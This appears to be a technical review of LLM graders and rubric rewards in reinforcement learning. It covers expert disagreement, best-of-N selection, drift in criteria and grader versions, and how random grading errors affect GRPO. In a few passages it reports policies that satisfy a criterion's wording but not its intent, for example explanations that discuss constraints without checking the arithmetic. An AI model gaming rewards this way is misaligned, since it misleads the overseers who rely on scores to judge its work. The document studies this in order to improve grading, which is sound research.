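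An education expert who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert clearly preferred one set in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, choosing the person's codes 265 times and the model's 250 times. Random choices would also have produced an even split, but the expert's preferences varied by model. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes in 58.8% of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 37.3%. The overall split therefore depends on which models the researchers included.

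The results for individual codes show how a consensus can mislead. The human coders agreed moderately well, at 0.48, on when a message was about developing skills in English language arts. When only one of two code sets contained this code, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' applications and 30% of the humans'. The human coders apparently read the code more narrowly than the expert did. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting material to students' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the humans' applications and 27% of the models'.

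The human coders may have agreed more with each other partly because they had discussed the codebook and borderline cases over three rounds of calibration. The expert's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth, because there was only one expert, the typical code had only 18 disputed comparisons, and a preference for a whole set of codes could have depended on the other codes in it. The study shows that the group with higher agreement is not always the one an expert prefers, but a different expert might have sided with the human coders.

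### Is human agreement a ceiling?

When experts disagree, no grader can match all of them, so their agreement with each other may seem to be the highest score a grader could reach. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) makes a version of this argument. Across 60,896 verdicts on whether responses met HealthBench criteria, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77.0% of all verdicts were "met", this corresponds to an alpha below 0.4, well short of Krippendorff's lower cut-off. The paper argues that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of about 0.71 therefore reflects this disagreement, not a weakness of the model relative to physicians.

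Disagreement between physicians limits a grader's score, but the limit is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. Two physicians judged nearly every case and gave the same verdict 77.5% of the time. A grader that matched them whenever they agreed would also match one of the two whenever they disagreed, so it would agree with a randomly chosen physician on about 89% of cases. A grader that scores only 77.5% therefore has room to improve, and a higher score doesn't necessarily show better medical judgment.

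Not all of this disagreement is a legitimate difference of expert opinion. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% of cases with no tagged uncertainty. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, although these tags explain only about 3% of its variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the rest is individual inconsistency.

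The usual comparison can also make a grader look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) re-examined data in which six people rated how well 400 descriptions of software changes explained the reason for the change. On the half with the most disagreement, alpha was 0.40 among the people but 0.63 between GPT-4 and their median rating. A median is easier to match because it is less erratic than one person's ratings. Comparing each person with the median of the other five gave an alpha of 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

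Selecting disputed items creates a second distortion. When a person was put in the grader's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to outperform the remaining people by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. Across all items, the best graders from the original studies scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, though not every difference was statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. These studies used five-point ratings, so the size of the gap may differ for met/not-met verdicts.

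The strongest objection to a human ceiling is that a single label can misrepresent even one person's opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater considers more than one answer reasonable. Suppose raters think that 100 comments are toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but choose "not toxic" when they must pick one answer. A grader that never notices the toxic reading will agree with them on every comment. A grader that notices both readings but picks "toxic" will agree with them on none, although a moderator who wants to remove anything arguably toxic would prefer the second grader.

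Guerdan and colleagues compared graders on 11 rating tasks, using both the usual method, which relies on single answers, and one that allows several. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the usual method but made decisions 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small, which the usual method ranked seventh out of eight. The final version of the paper adds a ninth model and puts the largest such difference at 31%. However, the researchers simulated the full set of answers people would consider reasonable, under a range of assumptions, instead of asking people for them, so the figures show how large the problem could be rather than how large it usually is.

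Their first recommendation is to tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. A reward team can do this by writing the rule into the criterion. Without such a rule, the result depends on which expert is chosen. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that, on 50 medical responses to questions with missing information, four graders credited an appropriate response 14 to 32 percentage points more often than the stricter clinician, who did so in 52% of cases. The evidence that the graders were lenient was weaker when they were compared with the most lenient clinician. Similarly, Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a grader by its agreement with their bar examiners would build in the majority's reading of an unclear regulation. A team may prefer that reading, but it should choose it deliberately.

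### Choosing the best of several responses

Even with sound labels, a judge can have high overall agreement and still choose poorly between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but the correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its choices achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved.

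The overall correlation was higher mainly because some prompts had generally better responses than others. These differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, but they don't help a grader choose between responses to the same prompt.

An example from the paper has four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the grader gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. If a second prompt has four responses, each worse by 0.60, and the grader gives them all the same low score, its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality across the eight responses. But they don't distinguish between responses to the same prompt, so every advantage under GRPO would be zero.

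Easy comparisons inflate the figures further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible improvement rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at choosing among the original four responses. A team should therefore test a grader on responses that are as similar to each other as those it will compare in training.

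Overall correlation still has some use for comparing graders. In a smaller test with five models, overall correlation ranked them in the same order as the share of possible improvement they achieved, from GPT-5.2 at 69.4% to Llama 3.3 70B at 18.6%. The correlation within prompts swapped two of them. Five models are too few to settle which measure is better for comparing graders, but the overall correlation doesn't show how much improvement a grader's choices will produce.

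Ties were a large part of GPT-5's problem, since about two-thirds of the pairs received identical scores. In a separate test, asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four responses that accounted for the compute used, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

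As in the psychosis study, overall agreement can hide disagreement on a single criterion. For the trading explanations, Chang and colleagues found an average weighted kappa of 0.72 between graders on the overall score but only 0.20 on whether an explanation took account of the portfolio's constraints. All three graders ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first among the four models that wrote the explanations, but they disagreed on the order of the other three. Chang and colleagues rewrote the constraint criterion so that the top rating required explicit arithmetic, and had GPT-5.5 regrade 120 explanations. Qwen3 replaced Claude in first place on that criterion, which suggests that explanations had scored well under the vaguer wording by discussing constraints without checking the numbers.

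## How categories drift during grading and training

When Chang and colleagues rewrote their criterion about portfolio constraints, they knew when its meaning had changed and could regrade explanations under the new version. A criterion's meaning can also change without an edit. In category drift, graders change what they count as part of a category while its label, and often its wording, stays the same. Verdicts with the same label may then measure different things at the start and end of a project.

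Drift has four main sources: people revise a criterion after seeing responses, a team of coders moves away from the written definition together, a developer replaces the grader or its prompt, and the policy starts to produce responses unlike those on which the team tested the grader. In the last case the grader still applies the same rule, but different kinds of responses now satisfy it, so a "met" verdict no longer means what it did during testing.

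Shan and Shao call the problem semantic drift and name similar causes: the policy's responses change, the policy learns to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its intent, and some systems retrain the grader while the policy trains. They present this as a synthesis of the literature rather than an established finding. Much of the evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning.

### People revise a criterion as they grade

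Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs, writes code or grading prompts to check each criterion, and selects the checks that best match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners who had built applications with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and was told not to extract hashtags.

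Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria, which is category drift in the strict sense. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

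Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One decided, after grading several outputs, that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not yield the entity Nike, while another wanted the entity kept, without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

This drift makes gold labels inconsistent. Suppose someone labels 200 responses and switches the rule from "all entities" to "most entities" after the first 80. If one response in five has a single exception among three entities, about 16 of the early labels contradict the later rule. A grader that applies the later rule perfectly will seem wrong on about 8% of the responses unless the person regrades the first 80.

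Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing if they had more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they read more assignments. The 40-minute sessions were too short to show whether they are right, and the study didn't count how many grades changed.

A criterion that changes after people see responses may have improved, or it may just describe the responses they happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examined this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services, and five language models. For each of three tasks, every participant and model wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then read three outputs and refined or added criteria.

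Some of the later criteria were clearly improvements. When an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. Other criteria seem to have been fitted to the outputs. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but wrote an average of 1.4 after reading the outputs, several of which used headings and lists. The language models' criteria followed the outputs most closely. After reading outputs that multiplied both sides of an equation by 4, one model made that step a requirement, so a response that solved the equation by another valid method would lose marks.

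Szymanski and colleagues leave open whether they observed drift or overfitting, since they didn't test whether the later criteria produced better scores. Applying the revised criteria to fresh responses, as in a codebook pilot, would test this. If a revised criterion brings verdicts closer to an expert's independent judgment on the original batch but not on the fresh one, the revision has probably just fitted the original batch. *CritiQ* (2025), which has an AI agent revise quality criteria to match human preferences, also reports that further refinement doesn't always raise accuracy and can overfit, especially when there are few examples.

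### Coders move away from the definition together

Researchers who code behaviour from direct observation or video call a related problem observer drift. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code a videotape of mothers and children, using 19 categories for a person's behaviour and 7 for other people's reactions. Each student trained until they had matched a master coding at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. The students then coded new segments that they believed no one else would code, although every segment had a master coding.

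Students' agreement with the master coding fell by an average of 16% after training ended. It fell whether they expected no checks, announced spot checks, or random checks of about a fifth of their work. Students in the spot-check group did better on the announced days than on the days before and after, so a team that relied only on the announced days would have overestimated the students' reliability.

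Accuracy dropped abruptly and then held steady, which doesn't quite fit a gradual shift in meaning. It was also lower for segments with more complex behaviour. The students may have taken less care, or may never have fully mastered the code. Taplin and Reid compared each student with the master coding, not with the other students, so their experiment doesn't show a team drifting together.

Drift is harder to detect when a whole team drifts together, because the usual reliability check compares its members with each other. Suppose two coders judge whether 100 responses explain a risk. Fifty explain it, 20 only mention it, and 30 ignore it. At first both coders follow the definition and pass 50. After several weeks of discussing doubtful cases, both accept a bare mention and pass 70. Their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1 both times, but their accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80% and their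 false positive rate has risen from 0 to 40%. The human coders in the study by Liu and colleagues may be an example, since they apparently read a code about language arts more narrowly than an outside expert did.

Coding can stay consistent over a long project. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports minimal variation over nine months of coding, although it cites earlier work on athletes' behaviour that found drift within one week. An outside coder can also catch drift early. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, one examiner coded all the brushing movements. A second examiner, who couldn't see the first one's results, recoded ten randomly chosen videos, and the comparison showed that the first had drifted.

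The people who write a grading model's gold labels can drift by talking to colleagues, although a model with fixed weights doesn't. Something similar happens when a policy supplies its own labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the majority answer among the policy's responses counted as correct. Within about 260 steps, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48, while the reward kept rising. The responses increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

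### A new grader under the old rubric

A new grader may apply the same rubric differently. Few studies have directly measured what happens when a developer updates a grader during training, so the best evidence comes from comparisons made for other reasons. When Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as graders, GPT-4o's pass rates were up to 25 percentage points higher. If a team switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 during training and all criteria had equal weight, a gap of that size would lower the average reward by about 0.25 without any change in the policy. The grading format also affected pass rates, so changing the prompt amounts to changing the grader.

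Even ordinary software can grade the same answer differently depending on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested programs for checking mathematical answers on correct answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them, and across four configurations the acceptance rate ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Answers in everyday notation would probably cause fewer disagreements, but the audit shows that a program's name alone doesn't identify the rule it applies.

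Under GRPO, switching grader versions between training steps does limited harm by itself. The new version may reward different qualities, but it grades all the responses in a group by the same standard. Switching in the middle of a group does more harm. If GPT-4o graded half the responses to a prompt and GPT-5.1 the other half, the first half would tend to receive positive advantages just because GPT-4o is the more lenient grader.

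*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, includes version-locked evaluation in its research agenda. For a reward grader, this means recording the exact model version, prompt and settings and keeping them fixed during a run, which is fully possible only with an archived model.

### New responses under an unchanged grader

Locking the grader doesn't prevent drift that comes from the policy. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's solutions without reference answers. They measured the true negative rate (the share of wrong solutions that a model rejects), which is one minus the false positive rate.

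When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. The Youden index can't be higher than the true negative rate, so it was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's solutions. Differences in problem difficulty don't explain the lower rejection rate, because Zhou and colleagues calculated it on problems for which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

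Weak models tended to make errors that were easy to see, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so the solution looked sound. Using a stronger judge only partly solved this problem. When the researchers used judges to filter solutions by strong models, GPT-4o improved the results barely more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

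Zhou and colleagues measured this outside training, using different finished models rather than successive versions of one policy. Their judges also had to decide whether a whole solution was correct, whereas a rubric may state the right answer in a criterion. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that graders with a reference make more errors as training progresses. They cite one direct observation, in which a model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate during training.

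Overall accuracy can rise even as a grader gets worse at telling correct responses from wrong ones. Suppose a policy starts with 40% correct responses, and its grader passes 90% of the correct ones and rejects 68% of the wrong ones. Later, 80% of the responses are correct, and the grader passes 98% of those but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises from 77% to 82%, because most responses are now correct and the grader passes nearly all of them, but the Youden index, which weights the two rates equally, falls from 0.58 to 0.15.

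A change in prompts can have the opposite effect. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges often worked out their own answer before comparing it with the response, and that answer was more often wrong on hard problems. A team that moves to harder prompts as its policy improves may therefore see more false negatives, particularly if the rubric contains no reference answer.

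### Finding drift with anchors and fresh labels

Ellgring (1978), in *Comment to J. Rojahn*, asked how researchers could tell observer drift from a real change in the behaviour they were observing. The same problem arises with reward graders. If the pass rate on a criterion rises from 60% to 75%, the policy may have improved or the grader may have become more lenient. Distinguishing the two requires grading both a fixed set of responses and a set that is updated as the policy changes.

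Before training, a team could collect about 300 responses, called anchors, that include clear and borderline cases. People who didn't write the rubric label them independently, using only the written definitions, and the team then freezes the set. The grader judges the anchors several times at the start to show how much its verdicts vary by chance. It regrades them at regular intervals and after every change to the model, prompt or settings.

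Suppose that rerunning the grader at the start changes about 12 of 300 verdicts (4%). After an update, 36 verdicts differ from the originals, and 30 of those have changed from "not met" to "met". That is three times the usual variation, and most of the changes go in one direction, so the new version is more lenient. Comparing its verdicts with the human labels then shows whether it is also more accurate.

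People need checking as well. The team can mix some anchors into people's ordinary work without saying which ones, since Taplin and Reid found that observers did better when they knew about a check. Finally, at each interval, people label a sample of the policy's current responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the team calculates the grader's false positive and false negative rates. The table shows what the team can find with each part.

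| Source of drift | Grader regrades the anchors | People relabel the anchors | People label fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People revise a criterion | Misses it, unless the new wording enters the prompt | Detects it | Shows more disagreement, which looks like grader error |
| Coders drift together | Misses it | Detects it, if outsiders made the original labels | Shows disagreement but not who has moved |
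| Grader or prompt replaced | Detects it | Misses it | May show new error rates, but not their cause |
| Policy produces new kinds of responses | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |

The three checks together identify the source of drift better than any one alone. If the grader and the people both judge the anchors as before, but errors on fresh responses have doubled, the likely cause is a change in the policy's responses.

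Shan and Shao propose a measure that uses only frozen responses:

$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}\big(s_t(c_k, x, y),\; s_0(c_k, x, y)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores for criterion $c_k$ on the same prompts $x$ and responses $y$ at the start of training and at step $t$. If the grader is unchanged and gives repeatable scores, the two sets of scores are identical and the measure is zero, whatever the policy has learned. The measure can therefore detect a changed grader, but not the two causes on Shan and Shao's list that lie in the policy. A correlation is also unaffected by a uniform shift, so the measure remains zero if a new grader adds one point to every rating. Shan and Shao note that nobody has yet validated the measure empirically.

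Fresh labels account for changes in the policy's responses, but estimating the grader's false positive rate takes larger samples as the policy improves. If 80% of the responses meet a criterion, a sample of 200 contains only about 40 that don't. If the grader passes 12 of these, the estimated false positive rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from roughly 18% to 45%. A team would need to label about 500 responses to find 100 that don't meet the criterion. It could instead label more of the responses that seem likely to fail, as long as it corrects for that selection when it estimates the rates.

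*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows why it matters to have people rate the same item twice. The researchers aligned a language model with people's ratings of research ideas, used it to select new AI-generated ideas, and had people rate those in a second wave. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but an unchanged idea written by a person scored 0.44 points higher in the second wave than in the first. The apparent improvement was therefore no larger than the change in the raters. After the researchers adjusted for that change, the difference between the two sets of AI ideas was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The correction is imprecise because it relies on only one unchanged idea, and the interval allows for a real gain or a real loss. Having people rate more unchanged ideas in both waves would narrow the interval.

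### Rubrics that change during training

Some methods revise the rubric on purpose while the policy trains. Shan and Shao list DR Tulu, which trains agents with GRPO, among those with evolving rubrics. They also describe another method, EvoLM, whose criteria changed from general ones such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specific ones such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The specific criterion is easier to grade against, but if 144 is wrong, every correct response will fail it.

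*RARE* (2026) revises criteria that have stopped being useful. When every response to a prompt gets full marks on several criteria, those criteria no longer affect the advantages under GRPO. A language model then compares the responses, looks for clear differences in quality, and writes new criteria to replace the old ones. This can restore the training signal and cover faults that appeared only after training began.

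Each new criterion in *RARE* keeps the identifier and maximum points of the one it replaces. The total number of points stays constant, but the same identifier now refers to a different requirement. A team that plots the pass rate by identifier will see a sudden drop from 100% on the day of the revision, although the policy hasn't become worse. The reward also no longer depends on the old requirement, so the policy could lose the ability to meet it without any penalty.

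Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the second criterion is replaced after step 400 because every response meets it. The team keeps the responses from steps 400 and 600 and scores both sets with both versions of the rubric:

| | Responses from step 400 | Responses from step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| New rubric | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The training log would contain only 0.90 and 0.81, which looks like a decline, but comparing these scores doesn't show how the policy changed under either rubric. The policy improved from 0.75 to 0.81 under the new rubric but got worse under the old one, because only 80% of its responses now meet the criterion that all of them used to meet.

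*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) used this kind of double scoring on systems that learn physical tasks. It ran 16 tasks in 20 layouts each and judged every attempt by both the original success criteria and a rewritten set. A system that had read the original criteria while learning scored lower under the rewritten ones on tasks where it had learned the specific procedure the original criteria rewarded. On tasks where the rewriting mostly fixed defects or relaxed thresholds, the two sets gave nearly the same scores. A rubric team could use the same comparison to decide whether a revision is small enough to continue the old reward curve or requires a new one.

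## What random grading errors do to the policy

Even a grader whose standards never drift will misjudge some responses. Some of its errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends on nothing about the response except whether it meets the criterion. A policy can't learn to trigger such errors, but they weaken the signal it learns from.

### One yes-or-no verdict

Suppose the reward is a single verdict, worth 1 if the grader passes the response and 0 if it doesn't. Write $a$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the false negative rate. A good response earns 1 with probability $1-b$ and a bad one with probability $a$, so their expected rewards differ by

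$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b = J$$

The average difference between the grades of good and bad responses is the Youden index. It is one full point for a perfect grader and falls to 0.8 when the false positive and false negative rates are both 0.1.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses:

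$$E[\hat{A} \mid \text{good}] - E[\hat{A} \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = (1-b) - Jp$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses that are bad, and $q$ is the share of all responses that the grader passes. The formula describes large groups. If half the responses are bad, a perfect grader passes half of them, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the gap is 2.0. With both error rates at 0.1, the grader still passes half and $\sigma$ is still 0.5, but the gap falls to 1.6.

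The loss grows when nearly all responses are good. If only 10% are bad, a perfect grader produces a $\sigma$ of 0.3 and a gap of 3.33. The noisy grader passes 82%, which raises $\sigma$ to 0.384 and cuts the gap by more than a third, to 2.08. $J$ is still 0.8, but the errors add variation to the rewards, and GRPO divides by it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the expected update to the policy shrinks by the same ratio.

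When $J$ is above zero, good responses get higher advantages on average and the policy moves towards them. At zero, the grader passes good and bad responses equally often, so the updates have no consistent direction. $J$ falls below zero when the two error rates add up to more than 1. The grader then passes bad responses more often than good ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues model how the share of bad responses changes during training:

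$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For any positive $J$, the share eventually falls to zero, so in this model errors affect how long training takes but not where it ends. They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their own formulas imply a longer delay near the end. With a perfect grader, the remaining share of bad responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Cutting the remaining share to a tenth then takes about 10 times as many steps instead of about 3.2 times.

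### From one verdict to a rubric

The same algebra extends to a rubric. Let criterion $j$ have weight $w_j$, false positive rate $a_j$ and Youden index $J_j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the response truly meets it and 0 otherwise. The expected verdict is $a_j + J_j z_j$, so the expected weighted total is

$$E[R \mid z] = \sum_j w_j a_j + \sum_j w_j J_j z_j$$

The first sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. In the second sum, a criterion of weight $w$ has an effective weight of $w$ times its own $J$. A criterion with a weight of 5 and a $J$ of 0.5 (effective weight 2.5) therefore counts for less than one with a weight of 3 and a $J$ of 0.9 (effective weight 2.7).

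Suppose response A meets only the first of these criteria and response B only the second. A scores higher under the rubric, 5 to 3, but B has the higher expected reward. Unequal $J$s can therefore reverse a preference, which a single noisy verdict with a positive $J$ can't do, and longer training would only strengthen the wrong preference. The prediction that errors merely delay learning therefore applies to a rubric only if its criteria have similar $J$s or the policy can satisfy all of them at once.

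This result is a derivation, not an experimental finding. It assumes that errors are random and occur at the same rates for every response to the prompt. It also assumes that the reward is a sum of separate verdicts, so it does not cover a single rating from 1 to 10. Errors on different criteria can be correlated, because correlation affects only the spread of the rewards. The result describes expected rewards, and the expected advantages in GRPO may not follow exactly the same proportions, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which also depends on the errors.

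*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) derives related weights from the theory of test scoring. It gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the criterion separates stronger responses from weaker ones. In one version of the model, the ranking of responses depends only on totals weighted by discrimination. In the paper's preferred version, difficulty can also change the ranking. Discrimination is broader than $J$ because, even with a perfect grader, a criterion can discriminate poorly if it has little to do with the rest of the rubric.

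Errors also scatter rewards around their expected values. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors partly cancel when a rubric has many criteria. With equal weights, the variance of the total error is the variance for one criterion divided by the number of criteria. This assumes the errors average zero, but a yes-or-no grader's errors can only raise the score on an unmet criterion and lower it on a met one, which is why the differences in reward between responses shrink. Adding criteria also doesn't help distinguish two responses that differ on just one of them. With ten equally weighted criteria, the difference in their rewards is a tenth of what it would be with one criterion, while the typical error falls only to about a third.

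### Error shares are not error rates

To calculate $J$, a team must first convert any errors published as shares of all verdicts into error rates. With a prevalence of $\pi$, the conversion is

$$a = \frac{\text{false positive share}}{1-\pi}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{false negative share}}{\pi}$$

The table applies it to three graders that Mahmoud and colleagues compared with their panel on medical prompts.

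| Grader | False positives, share of all verdicts | False negatives, share of all verdicts | Agreement with panel | J if 30% of criteria are met | J if 50% are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 61.9% | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Subtracting GPT-4o-mini's two error shares from 1 gives 0.829, well above its $J$. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, $J$ depends heavily on prevalence because nearly all its errors are false positives, which produce a very high false positive rate if few criteria are unmet. Prevalence rises as a policy improves, so a team needs to measure it on current responses.

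### Experiments with injected errors

Researchers can test these predictions by training on tasks with trustworthy rewards and corrupting the rewards at random. Rad and colleagues did this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's output) supplied the correct rewards. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight responses per problem. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

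| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results follow the order that $J$ predicts. But training stopped after two passes over the data, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. A length limit may also have contributed to the collapse at −0.1. The training software gave a reward of 0 to responses that exceeded the limit, which adds false negatives if a failing policy writes longer answers.

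At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-stage rates described above, but by those rates a grader without false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The advantage gap explains the result better. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because false positives add a lot of variation when most responses are bad. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because many groups have no passed response and so provide no signal. By the same formula, false negatives would do more damage once the policy solved most problems, so this experiment doesn't establish that random false positives are generally worse.

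Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used rewards that look more like a rubric's. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed. In their main experiment, they selected groups of 16 responses at a chosen rate and inverted every test result in those groups. Without errors, the average reward on 90 validation problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890 by late in training.

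| Groups inverted | J | Change in late reward, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At error rates up to 30%, the losses are small, but the intervals include losses of about 3 or 4 points. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the runs' final scores varied widely and averaged 0.355, below the starting level, but their best checkpoints averaged 0.599. The policy could still learn the right format because Plesner and colleagues had left the penalty for omitting the code block uncorrupted. In a small check on multiple-choice science questions, with only one run per setting, a model trained with 30% of groups inverted scored 0.603, against 0.600 without errors.

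El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the reward of each response separately and trained small models on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 69.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 65.7% to 59.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the two models lost 26.0 and 30.7 points. On a harder set of problems, rates of 0.3 and 0.4 lowered accuracy by 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B but only 0.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. These are single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference between these two models.

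### Why flips to single responses do more harm

Plesner and colleagues also compared four patterns of error at the same 10% rate. The table gives the best validation reward in each setting.

| What they inverted together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
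| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in grading individual responses lower performance by 3 to 5 points, while errors shared by the group lower it by about 1 point or less. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the same difference appears in both models.

Inverting the grades for a whole group replaces every reward $r$ with $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$, or 80% of the correct one at a 10% rate. Most updates for the group use the correct ranking and outweigh the occasional reversed one. Flipping the grades of single responses shrinks the expected difference in reward by the same factor, but it scrambles the ranking within the group.

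Flipping a single grade can also create a preference between equally good responses, whereas inverting a whole group's grades leaves them tied. At a 10% flip rate, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one flipped grade. These false signals average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. Groups of equally good responses also become more common as the policy improves. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra alone doesn't prove which pattern of errors trains a better policy.

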